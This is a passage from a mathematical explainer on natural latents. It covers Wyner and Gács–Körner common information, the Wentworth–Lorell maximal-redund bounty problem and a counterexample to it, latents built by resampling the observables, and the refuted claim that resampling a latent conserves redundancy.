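This is the converse half of what Wentworth and Lorell call guaranteed translatability. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of X1 and X2, and each has a latent that mediates between X1 and X2. Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Since Bob might use X1 or X2 itself, this is guaranteed only if her latent is natural, and minimality shows that a natural latent is enough. If Bob's latent leaves some of the dependence unexplained, the guarantee holds only to the extent that his mediation error is small.

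Let X1 be a fair bit and let X2 be a copy of it that is wrong with probability 0.1. All four pairs of values are possible, so they form a single block, and only a constant is an exact function of each observable. A constant does not mediate between X1 and X2, so there is no natural latent. There are many exact mediators, including X1 and X2, but for the same reason none is determined by all the others.

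### Three measures of common information

We can still ask which exact mediator carries the fewest bits about the observables, even if the other mediators do not determine it. This minimum is the measure of common information that Wyner proposed in 1975:

C_W = min I(X1,X2;Λ), over all Λ with I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

Wyner arrived at his common information, C_W, through a simulation problem. Two machines receive the same random string and cannot otherwise communicate. One must produce a long list of X1 values and the other a matching list of X2 values, so that the pairs look like independent draws from P[X1,X2]. C_W is the smallest number of shared random bits per draw that makes this possible. The Gács–Körner common information, C_GK, concerns the reverse task of extracting a shared string from the two lists.

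For the noisy bit, the best mediator is a hidden fair bit of which X1 and X2 are independent noisy copies. If the copies are each wrong with probability a, then X1 and X2 differ with probability 2a(1−a), so a must be about 0.053 to give 0.1. According to a formula of Wyner's that *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* reproduces,

C_W = 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(0.053) ≈ 0.873 bits,

where h is the entropy of a biased coin as before. A copy of X1 carries 1 bit, so the hidden bit is smaller. But X1 does not determine the hidden bit, and leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about it. The hidden bit is smallest by Wyner's measure without being minimal in the sense that translation requires.

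One identity, which holds for every latent, puts the two quantities on either side of the mutual information:

I(X1,X2;Λ) = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

The last two terms vanish for an exact redund, so it carries at most I(X1;X2) bits about the observables. The subtracted term vanishes for an exact mediator, so it carries at least I(X1;X2) bits. Therefore

C_GK ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C_W.

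For C_GK, this uses Ahlswede and Körner's result that the most information an exact redund can carry is H(J), where J is the block label. Allowing noise in the redund does not increase this maximum.

By the equality condition from the previous section, which *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) also states, all three quantities are equal if there is an exact natural latent, and otherwise both inequalities are strict. Here they are for some of the distributions above, in bits:

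| Observables | C_GK | I(X1;X2) | C_W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-block table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-block table with 1% moved | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Noisy bit, wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Ring | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The smallest total redundancy error that an exact mediator can have is C_W − I(X1;X2). This difference is not the same for the ring and the table with 1% moved, although C_GK is zero for both.

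For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ between 0 and 1, the gap is log(1+ρ), because *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* gives C_W as ½ log((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)) and the mutual information is ½ log(1/(1−ρ²)). As ρ approaches 1, both quantities grow without limit, but the gap never exceeds 1 bit. The best mediator is another Gaussian variable, and the observables are equally noisy copies of it. Its redundancy errors approach half a bit each as ρ approaches 1, the same as for the bias of a coin flipped in two large batches.

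### The problem of the maximal redund

An exact maximal redund always exists, unlike an exact minimal mediator. It is the block label J, which may or may not mediate. For the noisy bit, J is constant, so its mediation error is the whole mutual information. J is maximal there only because the other exact redunds also carry no information.

*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* restates the block argument in terms of a random chain, which suggests what goes wrong in the approximate case. The chain starts at a value of X1, moves to an X2 drawn given that X1, then to a new X1 drawn given that X2, and so on. If f(X1) = g(X2) with certainty, this common value never changes along the chain. If f(X1) and g(X2) occasionally disagree, the value can change at any step, and after many steps it may be unrelated to its starting value.

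Wentworth and Lorell posed the approximate version as a prize problem on 6 May 2025, in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*. Call Γ an ε-redund if I(Γ;X2|X1) and I(Γ;X1|X2) are both at most ε. Written with mutual informations, the conjecture is that there is a small constant K such that, for any X1 and X2 and any ε, some latent Ω satisfies three conditions:

1. Ω is a redund: I(Ω;X2|X1) ≤ Kε and I(Ω;X1|X2) ≤ Kε.
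2. Ω is maximal: I(Γ;X1,X2|Ω) ≤ Kε for every ε-redund Γ.
3. Ω contains little noise: H(Ω|X1,X2) ≤ Kε.

The bounds had to hold for large ε as well as small. The post said that a factor of 2 or 3 would definitely be good enough, and otherwise left it partly to its authors' judgement whether a bound was reasonable. They offered $500 for a proof, and another $500 if the bounds were good enough to settle their earlier conjecture that a stochastic natural latent guarantees a deterministic one. They said they might also pay part of the prize for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar theorems. On 22 August 2025 they reduced the total to $500 because they believed they had proved the earlier conjecture themselves, though this was the proof with the invalid step.

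A maximal redund would settle the earlier conjecture because it would have to absorb any natural latent. If Λ is a stochastic natural latent with each error at most ε, it is an ε-redund, so condition 2 gives I(Λ;X1,X2|Ω) ≤ Kε. Drawing Ω separately from Λ, we get

```
I(X1;X2|Ω) ≤ I(X1,Λ;X2|Ω)
           = I(Λ;X2|Ω) + I(X1;X2|Λ,Ω)
           ≤ Kε + I(X1,Ω;X2|Λ)
           = Kε + I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Ω;X2|X1,Λ)
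           ≤ Kε + ε + Kε
```

So Ω mediates to within (2K+1)ε. By conditions 1 and 3, H(Ω|X1) and H(Ω|X2) are at most 2Kε, which makes Ω a deterministic natural latent.

Satisfying all three conditions together is the hard part. A constant satisfies conditions 1 and 3. A copy of X1 satisfies conditions 2 and 3 with K = 1, because I(Γ;X1,X2|X1) equals I(Γ;X2|X1). But its redundancy error is H(X1|X2), which can be very large.

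#### Joining redunds together

An obvious candidate for Ω is the collection of all the ε-redunds, treated as one variable. A commenter suggested this, with about 30% confidence, and one of the post's authors replied that it was a natural starting point and works in the exact case. In the approximate case the errors accumulate. If Γ1, ..., Γk are ε-redunds drawn separately given the observables, the chain rule gives

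I(Γ1,...,Γk;X2|X1) ≤ I(Γ1;X2|X1) + ... + I(Γk;X2|X1) ≤ kε,

and the same with X1 and X2 exchanged. When ε = 0, this is zero for any k. When ε is positive, the guarantee becomes weaker with each redund we add, and there is no limit on how many there are. The reply in the thread pointed to a similar difficulty with condition 3, since the collection contains the noise of every redund in it.

Another commenter, who had spent some time on essentially the same problem, was pessimistic about a proof and proposed a numerical test. The test would train a function Ω to have as much entropy as possible within limits on its redundancy error and noise. It would then train many other redunds to differ from Ω and from each other, and check whether Ω still captured the information they contained about the observables. The commenter then thought of a counterexample.

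### A counterexample

The construction uses many independent pieces of shared information, each of which cannot be separated from unshared information. Let X1 = (A1, ..., An) and X2 = (B1, ..., Bn) be strings of n bits. The bits of X1 are fair and independent, and each Bi is a copy of Ai that is wrong with probability p.

Every Ai is a redund whose larger error is h(p), because X1 determines it exactly and X2 leaves h(p) bits of uncertainty about it. With ε = h(p), a maximal redund Ω must almost determine each of the n bits while keeping its own redundancy errors below Kε, however large n is. Together, the Ai are X1 itself, which has an error of nh(p), so joining the redunds here multiplies the error by their number.

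The commenter did not prove that every other choice of Ω fails too, which would require ruling out a latent that keeps most of the shared information while dropping nearly all the unshared information. They thought such a latent was obviously impossible but that proving this might be annoying, and they attached a proof attempt by OpenAI's o3 model that they had not checked.

Two results of Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran from the previous section are enough to fill the gap. They concern independent copies of a pair, and the behaviour of latents whose redundancy errors approach zero. Because the n pairs of bits are independent, the errors of Ω over the separate pairs add up to no more than its error over the whole strings:

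```
I(Ω;B1|A1) + ... + I(Ω;Bn|An) ≤ I(Ω;X2|X1) ≤ Kε
I(Ω;A1|B1) + ... + I(Ω;An|Bn) ≤ I(Ω;X1|X2) ≤ Kε
```

So there is some i for which the two redundancy errors of Ω over (Ai,Bi) total at most 2Kε/n. As n grows, this approaches zero. But all four values of (Ai,Bi) are possible, so an exact redund over this pair is independent of it and leaves the whole mutual information, 1 − h(p) bits, unexplained. The region of tension is closed, so a latent cannot do much better than this when its redundancy errors are merely very close to zero. If there were a suitable Ω for every n, we would therefore have

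1 − h(p) ≤ Kh(p),

because condition 2 implies I(Ai;Bi|Ω) ≤ H(Ai|Ω) ≤ Kh(p). This is false whenever h(p) is less than 1/(K+1). For any proposed K, we can choose a small enough p and then a large enough n to break the conjecture.

With K = 3 and p = 0.01, strings of 1,000 bits are more than long enough. For at least one i, the redundancy errors of Ω total less than 0.0005 bits. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of their KL divergence, then shows that Ω leaves more than 0.7 bits of uncertainty about that Ai, but condition 2 allows at most 0.24 bits.

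No bound that depends only on ε can work for all observables, even if it is larger than Kε. If ε is 1 bit and p is one in a million, a string can have more than 46,000 noisy bits and still be a redund with an error of at most 1 bit. With enough independent strings like this, any Ω whose error stays bounded must miss almost everything in at least one of them. We can make the amount it misses as large as we like by making p smaller.

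This completed version of the counterexample is not in the thread and does not appear to have been published elsewhere, so it has not had independent review. However, it uses only the chain rule and two published theorems, and it makes the conjecture as posed unlikely to be true.

### Possible repairs, and the theorem of August 2026

The commenter also suggested three ways to weaken the conjecture. One is to let the permitted error of Ω grow with how much shared information it contains. This seems fair in the counterexample, where a copy of X1 has n times the error of a single bit but also n times the shared information. Another is to judge a redund by the fraction of its entropy that is shared, instead of by its error in bits. A third is to restrict the claim to observables with a suitable structure, such as a sparse hierarchy. The commenter did not prove any of these versions or state their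 bounds precisely.

The theorem of August 2026 settles the earlier conjecture about deterministic natural latents by a different method, which doesn't imply that maximal redunds exist. The theorem compares sums of errors that include the mediation error. For the strings of noisy bits, the best such sum grows in proportion to n, so the theorem allows the deterministic latent's error to grow with n too. Under the maximal redund conjecture, that error would have stayed fixed. Since the theorem, nobody appears to have solved the redund problem, published a refutation or revised the problem's statement.

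The theorem does give a partial result when combined with the inequality for noisy latents. If the observables have a stochastic natural latent whose errors sum to s, they also have a deterministic one, Ω, whose errors sum to at most Cs. Every ε-redund Γ, drawn separately from Ω, then satisfies

I(Γ;X1,X2|Ω) ≤ Cs + 2ε.

So Ω is approximately maximal when Cs is small, or at least comparable to ε. For long strings of noisy bits, s is proportional to n, and the bound is too weak to be useful.

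## Can a natural latent be built by resampling the observables?

If three or more observables have a good natural latent under strong redundancy, one round of resampling yields a natural latent. With two observables, the resampled latent can be far worse than the best one. If we repeat the resampling forever, only exactly redundant information survives, and most distributions have none.

To resample an observable, we discard its value and draw a new one from its distribution given the other observables. In the die example, we first guessed that the bias was the latent. Resampling doesn't require such a guess because it needs only the joint distribution P[X].

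### One observable at a time

*Abstractions as Redundant Information*, a post that predates the definition of natural latents, introduces the idea with human genomes. We start with many people's genomes, discard one, and draw a replacement based on the others. The others agree at most positions, so the new genome must match them there. If 10% of them have a mutation at some position, the new genome has it with a probability of about 10%. We then redraw another genome, chosen at random, in the same way, and repeat this many times. The sequence that everyone shares survives because the remaining genomes contain it at every step, while the details of any one person's genome are eventually lost.

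Let X⁰ be the original values and Xᵗ the values after t redraws. The post defines the redundant information as the information about X⁰ that remains in Xᵗ as t goes to infinity. This resampling is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way to sample from complicated distributions, so its long-run behaviour is well understood.

For two observables with finitely many values, repeated resampling preserves only the block label J. Each redraw moves along a row or column of the table, so the process never leaves its block, and its position within the block eventually stops depending on where it started. With more observables, a block contains all the combinations reachable from one another by changing one observable at a time. If every combination has positive probability, there is only one block, so resampling preserves no information about the starting values.

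The post's smallest example is a coin flip and a written record of it. If the record is always right, each redraw returns the original value, so the bit is never lost. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw may introduce an error, and less than 0.001 bits of the original information remain after 20 redraws.

The limit also erases information that is almost perfectly redundant. In the two-block table with 1% of the probability moved, each redraw switches halves with probability 1%. About 0.6 bits of the original label remain after 10 redraws, about 0.01 bits after 100, and none in the limit. The Gács–Körner common information has the same discontinuity.

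#### The order of the limits

Having many observables can slow the loss. Suppose we measure a stick n times, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, and have no useful prior information about its length. We redraw the length given the measurements, then redraw all the measurements given the new length, and repeat. The new length typically differs from the old average measurement by about σ/√n, and the new average differs from the new length by about the same amount. After T rounds, the average has therefore drifted by about σ√(2T/n). With a million measurements, the drift is about 0.014σ after 100 rounds and 1.4σ after a million rounds.

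We lose all information about the length if T goes to infinity first, and none if n does. The post is about information that takes a very long time to fade, so it considers infinitely many observables. It leaves the question of how to combine the two limits to a future mathematician and aims only for "physics-level rigor".

In that setting, the post sketches a proof of a form of mediation. Suppose each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours, as small patches of metal in a gear do. Information travelling from one patch to a distant one must cross many nested layers of metal, and it can shrink at each layer but never grow. Anything that crosses arbitrarily many layers must eventually pass from one to the next without loss, so separate layers each determine it. Resampling preserves this information, because whenever we redraw a variable in one layer, another layer still determines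 it. Distant patches are therefore independent given everything that survives resampling, such as the gear's speed of rotation. Neighbouring patches may still be dependent because they rattle against each other, so what survives need not mediate between all the observables.

A commenter under the post pointed out that the theorem assumes a summary of the surviving information and does not show that a compact one exists. With a fixed finite number of observables there may be nothing to summarize, and with infinitely many the surviving information may itself be infinite. The commenter also questioned the choice of variables. If each variable already describes one pencil, whoever chose the variables has done much of the abstraction before the resampling begins.

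### All the observables at once

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, from June 2024, avoids the infinite limit by resampling only once. For each i, we draw a copy X′i from the distribution of Xi given all the other observables. We draw the copies separately, always using the original values, and keep those values. The latent is the list of copies, X′ = (X′1, ..., X′n):

P[X′=x′|X=x] = P[X1=x′1|X₋₁=x₋₁] ··· P[Xn=x′n|X₋ₙ=x₋ₙ].

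For example, let X1, X2 and X3 be three batches of 500 rolls of the same die. To draw X′1, we compute the posterior over the die's bias given the 1,000 rolls in X2 and X3, sample a bias from it, and simulate 500 rolls with that bias. We do the same for X′2 and X′3, sampling a fresh bias each time. X′ consists of all 1,500 simulated rolls. They still reflect the die's bias, but their order is unrelated to that of the original rolls.

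For example, suppose we flip a coin in three batches, each long enough that the count of heads is close to normally distributed. The coin's bias has no mediation error, and each of its strong redundancy errors is ½ log 3 ≈ 0.79 bits. X′ has a mediation error of about 0.08 bits and strong redundancy errors of about 0.77 bits each, so it is nearly as good as the bias, even though we constructed it without referring to the bias. But with 1,000 flips in each batch, more than 2,000 bits of X′ remain uncertain even when we know all the observables, so it is useless as a deterministic natural latent.

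### The optimality theorem

The ideal latent would minimize every error at once, but reducing one error usually means increasing another. The post therefore uses a weaker standard it calls competitive optimality, which guarantees that X′ is never worse than any other latent by more than a known factor.

Let Λ be any latent over three observables, with mediation error ε_med and strong redundancy errors of at most ε_red. The theorem says that for each i,

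I(X′;X₋ᵢ|Xi) ≤ 9ε_med + 7ε_red.

The left-hand side is the strong redundancy error of X′. The theorem assumes that Λ also satisfies strong redundancy, so the post recommends first grouping single coin flips into two or three batches.

The mediation error of X′ needs no separate bound in terms of Λ, because X′i has the same joint distribution with X₋ᵢ as Xi has:

```
I(X′;X₋ᵢ|Xi) = H(X₋ᵢ|Xi) − H(X₋ᵢ|Xi,X′)
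             = H(X₋ᵢ|X′i) − H(X₋ᵢ|Xi,X′)    same joint distribution
             ≥ H(X₋ᵢ|X′) − H(X₋ᵢ|Xi,X′)     X′ includes X′i
             = I(Xi;X₋ᵢ|X′)
```

So the remaining dependence between Xi and the other observables, given X′, is at most the redundancy error for Xi. By the chain rule, the mediation error for all n observables together is at most n − 1 times the largest redundancy error.

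#### The proof for three observables

The post proves the redundancy bound with diagrams, using the rules for combining them from *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. These rules extend to approximate diagrams by adding up the errors. The proof's four steps are easier to check when written in terms of mutual information. As before, we draw the two latents, Λ and X′, independently given the observables.

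**Step 1.** Any one observable approximately mediates between the other two:

```
I(X2;X3|X1) ≤ I(X2,Λ;X3|X1)
            = I(Λ;X3|X1) + I(X2;X3|X1,Λ)
            ≤ ε_red + ε_med
```

This lets us test whether a natural latent exists using only the observables. In the coin example, I(X2;X3|X1) is about 0.21 bits, well below the upper bound of 0.79 bits obtained from the bias.

**Step 2.** X′ satisfies weak redundancy, with I(X′;X3|X1,X2) ≤ 2(ε_med + ε_red). We can bound the contribution of each copy separately. X′3 contributes nothing, because we drew it using only X1 and X2. For X′2,

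```
I(X′2;X3|X1,X2) ≤ I(X′2;X2,X3|X1)
                = I(X′2;X3|X1) + I(X′2;X2|X1,X3)
                = I(X2;X3|X1)
                ≤ ε_med + ε_red
```

In the third line, we can replace X′2 by X2 because the two have the same joint distribution with X1 and X3. The other term is zero because we drew X′2 from X1 and X3 without using X2. The same argument works for X′1.

**Step 3.** Λ approximately mediates between the observables and X′. For X3,

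```
I(X′,X1,X2;X3|Λ) = I(X1,X2;X3|Λ) + I(X′;X3|X1,X2,Λ)
                 ≤ ε_med + 2(ε_med + ε_red)
```

The second term is at most the weak redundancy error from step 2, because Λ gives no further information about X′ once we know the observables. X1 and X2 satisfy the same bound, so by the chain rule I(X′;X|Λ) ≤ 9ε_med + 6ε_red.

**Step 4.** If X1 gives nearly all the available information about Λ, and Λ accounts for nearly all the dependence between X and X′, then X1 also gives nearly all the available information about X′:

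```
I(X′;X2,X3|X1) ≤ I(X′,Λ;X2,X3|X1)
               = I(Λ;X2,X3|X1) + I(X′;X2,X3|X1,Λ)
               ≤ ε_red + 9ε_med + 6ε_red
```

This is the stated bound, and exchanging the observables proves it for X2 and X3.

None of these steps relies on the resampling claim that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood refuted in 2025. That claim, from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy Approximately*, concerns redrawing Λ from a single observable, which changes the joint distribution of Λ and X. The 2024 proof redraws only observables, each from its exact distribution given all the others, so the swap in step 2 adds no error.

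### More observables

The post states its constants only for three observables. If we repeat the four steps for n observables, we must count n − 1 copies in step 2 and n observables in step 3. The resulting bound is n²ε_med + (n² − n + 1)ε_red, which grows quadratically in n.

Bounding one copy at a time gives a better result. Step 1 holds in the same form for any n: given one observable, any other has at most ε_med + ε_red bits of information about all the rest. For the copy X′3 we then have

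```
I(X′3;X|Λ) = I(X′3;X1|Λ) + I(X′3;X₋₁|Λ,X1)
           ≤ I(X′3,X2;X1|Λ) + (ε_med + ε_red)
           = I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(X′3;X1|Λ,X2) + (ε_med + ε_red)
           ≤ ε_med + 2(ε_med + ε_red)
```

The same bound holds for each of the n copies. Adding them and applying step 4 gives

I(X′;X₋ᵢ|Xi) ≤ 3nε_med + (2n+1)ε_red.

At n = 3 this is again 9ε_med + 7ε_red.

The redundancy error of X′ sometimes has to grow with n. Let the observables be n random bits, uniform except that an even number of ones is slightly more likely than an odd number. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error ε is the tiny amount of information in this bias. Each copy X′i is a noisy indicator of whether the other bits contain an odd or even number of ones, and carries about ε bits of information. The n copies depend on different sets of bits, so when ε is small enough, the information they carry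 barely overlaps and the redundancy error of X′ is about nε. The coefficient 3n is therefore at most about three times too large.

### Two observables

Step 1 needs a third observable, so the proof doesn't cover the case of two. No theorem for two observables is possible with this construction, although the post's authors expected that a proof should exist and would probably improve the constants.

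Let X2 be a string of 1,000 fair random bits, and let X1 be a copy of X2 that is entirely blank with probability 1%. If the latent is a copy of X1, the only error is the uncertainty about whether X1 is blank given X2, so the errors sum to h(0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits.

The resampled latent is much worse. When X1 is blank, X′1 still contains the whole string 99% of the time, because we draw X′1 from X2 and not from X1. The redundancy error is therefore

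I(X′;X2|X1) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000 = 9.9 bits.

As the string gets longer, this error grows without limit while the error for the copy of X1 stays at 0.081 bits, so no constant factor works in every case.

If a third observable also contained the string, there would no longer be a good latent. X2 and X3 would then share 10 bits on average that X1 does not reveal, so by step 1 every latent, including X′, would have ε_med + ε_red of at least 10 bits.

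For two observables, a constant or a copy of one observable can serve as a fallback. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* notes that the errors of the best such fallback always sum to the smallest of H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) and I(X1;X2). In the example with the blank copy, this fallback has less than a hundredth of the error of X′.

### Normal distributions

The construction is easy to carry out for normal distributions. The post's method takes the covariance matrix of the observables and returns the covariances that describe X′, from which all the errors follow by linear algebra. Its test case is a standard normal variable θ and 24 noisy measurements of it, Xi = θ + ½Zi, where the Zi are independent standard normal errors. The calculation of X′ uses only the distribution of the measurements. The errors, in bits, are:

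| Error | θ | X′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy, one measurement | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

The precision of an estimate of θ, which is the reciprocal of its variance, is 1 before any measurements, 5 after one and 97 after all 24. The strong error for θ is therefore ½ log(97/5) ≈ 2.139 bits. Together the measurements carry 3.30 bits of information about θ, so a single measurement lacks nearly two thirds of it. Under strong redundancy, θ is a rather poor natural latent here, and X′ is about equally poor.

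Because X′ is competitively optimal, a large error for X′ limits how small the errors of any other latent can be. The post concludes that 9ε_med + 7ε_red is at least 2.13 bits for every latent over these measurements. But the constants 9 and 7 are for three observables. For 24 observables, the bound derived above gives 72ε_med + 49ε_red ≥ 2.13 bits, which is a much weaker restriction.

Grouping the measurements into three batches of eight recovers the smaller constants. A latent's errors over the batches are no larger than its errors over the single measurements, and X′ constructed from the batches has strong redundancy errors of about 0.75 bits. Every latent must therefore satisfy 9ε_med + 7ε_red ≥ 0.75. The theorem still allows a latent that mediates exactly to have a strong redundancy error as low as 0.11 bits, about a twentieth of θ's.

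A reader asked under *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* how to find the natural latents in a language model. The reply was that people would typically find a candidate by some other method and then check the conditions. The resampling result is mainly useful for ruling out better latents, for example when designing a toy environment whose natural latents are known in advance. According to the reply, this had once seemed the central use of the theory. It was still an open question whether the conditions are best checked by sampling data or by analysing a model's internal mechanism.

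#### A benchmark with two normal variables

Two standard normal observables with correlation ρ between 0 and 1 give a benchmark with exact formulas. Let Λ be their best exact mediator from the previous section, a standard normal cause that they share:

Xi = √ρ Λ + √(1−ρ) Zi,

where Z1 and Z2 are independent standard normal noise. The variance of Λ is 1 − ρ given X1 and (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) given both observables, so each redundancy error is ½ log(1+ρ).

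We can also calculate the errors of X′ directly, although the theorem does not cover two observables. Given X1, only X′1 tells us anything about X2, and each redundancy error is ½ log(1+ρ²). The mediation error is −½ log(1 − ρ²/(1+ρ²)²). In bits:

| ρ | I(X1;X2) | Each redundancy error of Λ | Sum of errors of Λ | Each redundancy error of X′ | Mediation error of X′ | Sum of errors of X′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
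| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.585 | 0.161 | 0.126 | 0.448 |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 0.463 | 0.926 | 0.428 | 0.205 | 1.061 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.496 | 0.993 | 0.493 | 0.207 | 1.193 |
| 0.9999 | 6.14 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 1.207 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.99, each redundancy error of Λ is 0.496 bits, while the observables share 2.83 bits of information. The sum of the errors falls from 35% of the shared information at ρ = 0.99 to 16% at ρ = 0.9999, although the errors do not vanish as ρ approaches 1. Below about ρ = 0.84, the sum exceeds the shared information, so a constant latent does better than Λ.

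## Does resampling a latent keep its errors small?

Replacing a latent with a fresh draw based on a single observable can multiply its errors by an arbitrarily large factor. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that the remaining redundancy error grows at most ninefold, but one of its steps was invalid. The ninefold bound does hold if we measure errors by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives rare events much less weight than KL divergence does.

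### The operation and the claim

The previous section redrew the observables and used the copies as a latent. Here the observables keep their values and we redraw an existing latent Λ. We discard its value and draw a new one, Λ′, from the distribution of Λ given X2:

P[X1=x1,X2=x2,Λ′=λ] = P[x1,x2] P[Λ=λ|x2].

We draw Λ′ without using X1, so I(Λ′;X1|X2) is exactly zero. Wentworth and Lorell used this resampling as a step in their proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too.

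Intuitively, the operation should do little damage. If Λ is a redund, X2 alone gives nearly the same distribution over Λ as both observables do, so a draw from one distribution should resemble a draw from the other. The theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy Approximately* was meant to make this precise. It assumes that every combination of values has positive probability, and it claims that if I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1) are both at most ε, then

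I(Λ′;X2|X1) ≤ 9ε.

Four distributions over the observables and the latent are enough to follow the proof, its failure and the later repairs:

```
P    the original joint distribution of X1, X2 and Λ
Q  = P[X1,X2] P[Λ|X1]
S  = P[X1,X2] P[Λ|X2]
R  = P[X1,X2] Σ P[x2|X1] P[Λ|x2]     summing over x2
```

S is the joint distribution of the observables and Λ′. The sum in the last line is the distribution of Λ′ given X1 alone, so R is the product that the diagram X2 → X1 → Λ′ represents. The three redundancy errors are therefore

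- I(Λ;X2|X1) = KL(P ‖ Q),
- I(Λ;X1|X2) = KL(P ‖ S),
- I(Λ′;X2|X1) = KL(S ‖ R).

The claim is that if Q and S are both within ε of P, then S is within 9ε of R.

### The attempted proof

If KL divergence were an ordinary distance, the proof would be short. S is close to P, P is close to Q, and Q turns out to be close to R, so S would be close to R by the triangle inequality. But KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, and KL(P ‖ S) can be very different from KL(S ‖ P). The proof therefore tries to replace it with the squared Hellinger distance,

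H²(P,Q) = Σ (√P − √Q)².

Its square root, H, is the straight-line distance between two vectors whose entries are the square roots of the probabilities, so H does satisfy the triangle inequality. Errors are in nats from here until the end of the next subsection.

**Step 1 scales the errors down.** Let Γ equal Λ with probability p, and otherwise take a constant value that Λ never takes. The constant value carries no information about the observables, so all the redundancy errors of Γ are exactly p times those of Λ, both before and after resampling. If some latent violated the claim, we could build another that violated it with errors as small as we liked, so it should be enough to prove the claim for tiny errors.

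**Step 2: replace KL by Hellinger distance.** When two distributions are close enough, a second-order Taylor expansion gives KL(P ‖ Q) ≈ 2H²(P,Q).

**Step 3** applies the triangle inequality to the route from S through P and Q to R. By assumption, H(P,S) and H(P,Q) are at most √(ε/2). For each value of X1, Q's distribution over the latent is the average of P[Λ|X1,x2] over x2, and R's is the average of P[Λ|x2] with the same weights. Squared Hellinger distance is convex, so taking the same average on both sides cannot increase it, and H(Q,R) ≤ H(S,P) ≤ √(ε/2). The whole route therefore has length at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this and doubling the result gives 9ε.

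A numerical search in the post seemed to support the result. In the cases it covered, the resampled error was at most about 4 times the sum of the two original redundancy errors, and at most about equal to the sum of those errors and the original mediation error.

### Why scaling does not help

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who wrote the January 2026 post, found the mistake after about 20 hours of working through the larger proof. Gillen had already commented that the scaling step felt like magic and made him suspicious. The mistake is using step 1, which is correct, to justify step 2.

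The approximation KL ≈ 2H² requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1 for each outcome. Scaling multiplies both probabilities by p. Their difference shrinks, but their ratio does not change. For example, suppose an outcome has probability rz under one distribution and z under another, and a second outcome has the remaining probability. For small z,

KL ≈ z(r ln r − r + 1) and 2H² ≈ 2z(√r − 1)².

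At r = 1.1, the KL divergence and 2H² differ by less than 2 percent. At r = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is about 6.4 times as large as 2H², and that ratio holds as z shrinks and both quantities go to zero.

Gillen and Harwood made this point by showing that a third-order term in the Taylor expansion does not vanish. One of the post's authors first replied that the term is multiplied by a probability that goes to zero, so the flaw was not obviously fatal. But the second-order term is multiplied by the same probability, so the third-order term does not become negligible by comparison. After checking the code and the algebra, Wentworth and Lorell agreed that the approximation was invalid.

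One direction of step 2 is still correct, because KL ≥ H² for any two distributions, so small KL errors imply small Hellinger errors. But the proof needed steps 1 and 2 to convert the conclusion from Hellinger distance back to KL divergence, which is not possible in general.

### The counterexamples

Gillen and Harwood found a numerical counterexample before they found the flaw. In the comments on the post, they reported a distribution for which the resampled error is more than 10 times the larger of the two original redundancy errors, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 9 times.

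Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar solutions, which put nearly all the probability on one outcome, in their own search, but had dismissed them as numerical error. Gillen and Harwood also suspected a numerical error, and one of them spent a day looking for it. They settled the matter with arbitrary-precision software.

Adapting their code, Wentworth and Lorell found a family of counterexamples in which the ratio has no upper bound. This time they divided by the sum of the two redundancy errors, which is a stricter test than dividing by the larger one. As the family's parameter grows without limit, some of the probabilities go to zero. One of their checks used probabilities of about 10^(−90).

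The claim also fails when the mediation error is included. For another of Gillen and Harwood's distributions, the resampled error is more than 9.77 times the largest of the three original errors, or 3.39 times their sum. The post's search had suggested a factor of about 1 for the sum. Gillen and Harwood then reported an example in which the ratio goes to infinity.

#### An example without a computer

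The example from the previous section contradicts the claim. There, X2 is a string of 1,000 random bits, and X1 is a copy of X2 except that it is blank 1% of the time. Let Λ be a copy of X1. Then Λ's only error is I(Λ;X1|X2) ≈ 0.081 bits.

Now draw Λ′ from X2. It equals the string with probability 99% and is blank with probability 1%, whether or not X1 is blank. Two of its errors are large:

- The redundancy error I(Λ′;X2|X1) is again 9.9 bits, because we drew X′1 in the same way in the previous section.
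- When Λ′ is blank, it tells us nothing about the observables, which share 990 bits. So I(X1;X2|Λ′) = 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 bits.

The sum of errors rises from 0.081 to 19.8 bits, a factor of about 245, and longer strings can make this factor arbitrarily large. The theorem's assumption of positive probabilities does not exclude the example, because we can mix in a tiny probability of every combination while changing the errors as little as we like.

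Drawing Λ′ from X1 would have done no harm here, since X1 determines Λ. But resampling from the better observable does not always work. Suppose there are two independent strings. The copy of the first in X1 may be blank, as may the copy of the second in X2, and Λ consists of these two copies. Resampling from either observable then causes the problem just described in one part of the latent.

### A weaker bound

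Step 3 is still a valid proof about Hellinger distance. If the two original redundancy errors are at most ε nats, then H²(P,Q) and H²(P,S) are at most ε, and the triangle inequality gives H²(S,R) ≤ 9ε. We can convert this into a bound on the KL error if no combination of observable values is extremely unlikely.

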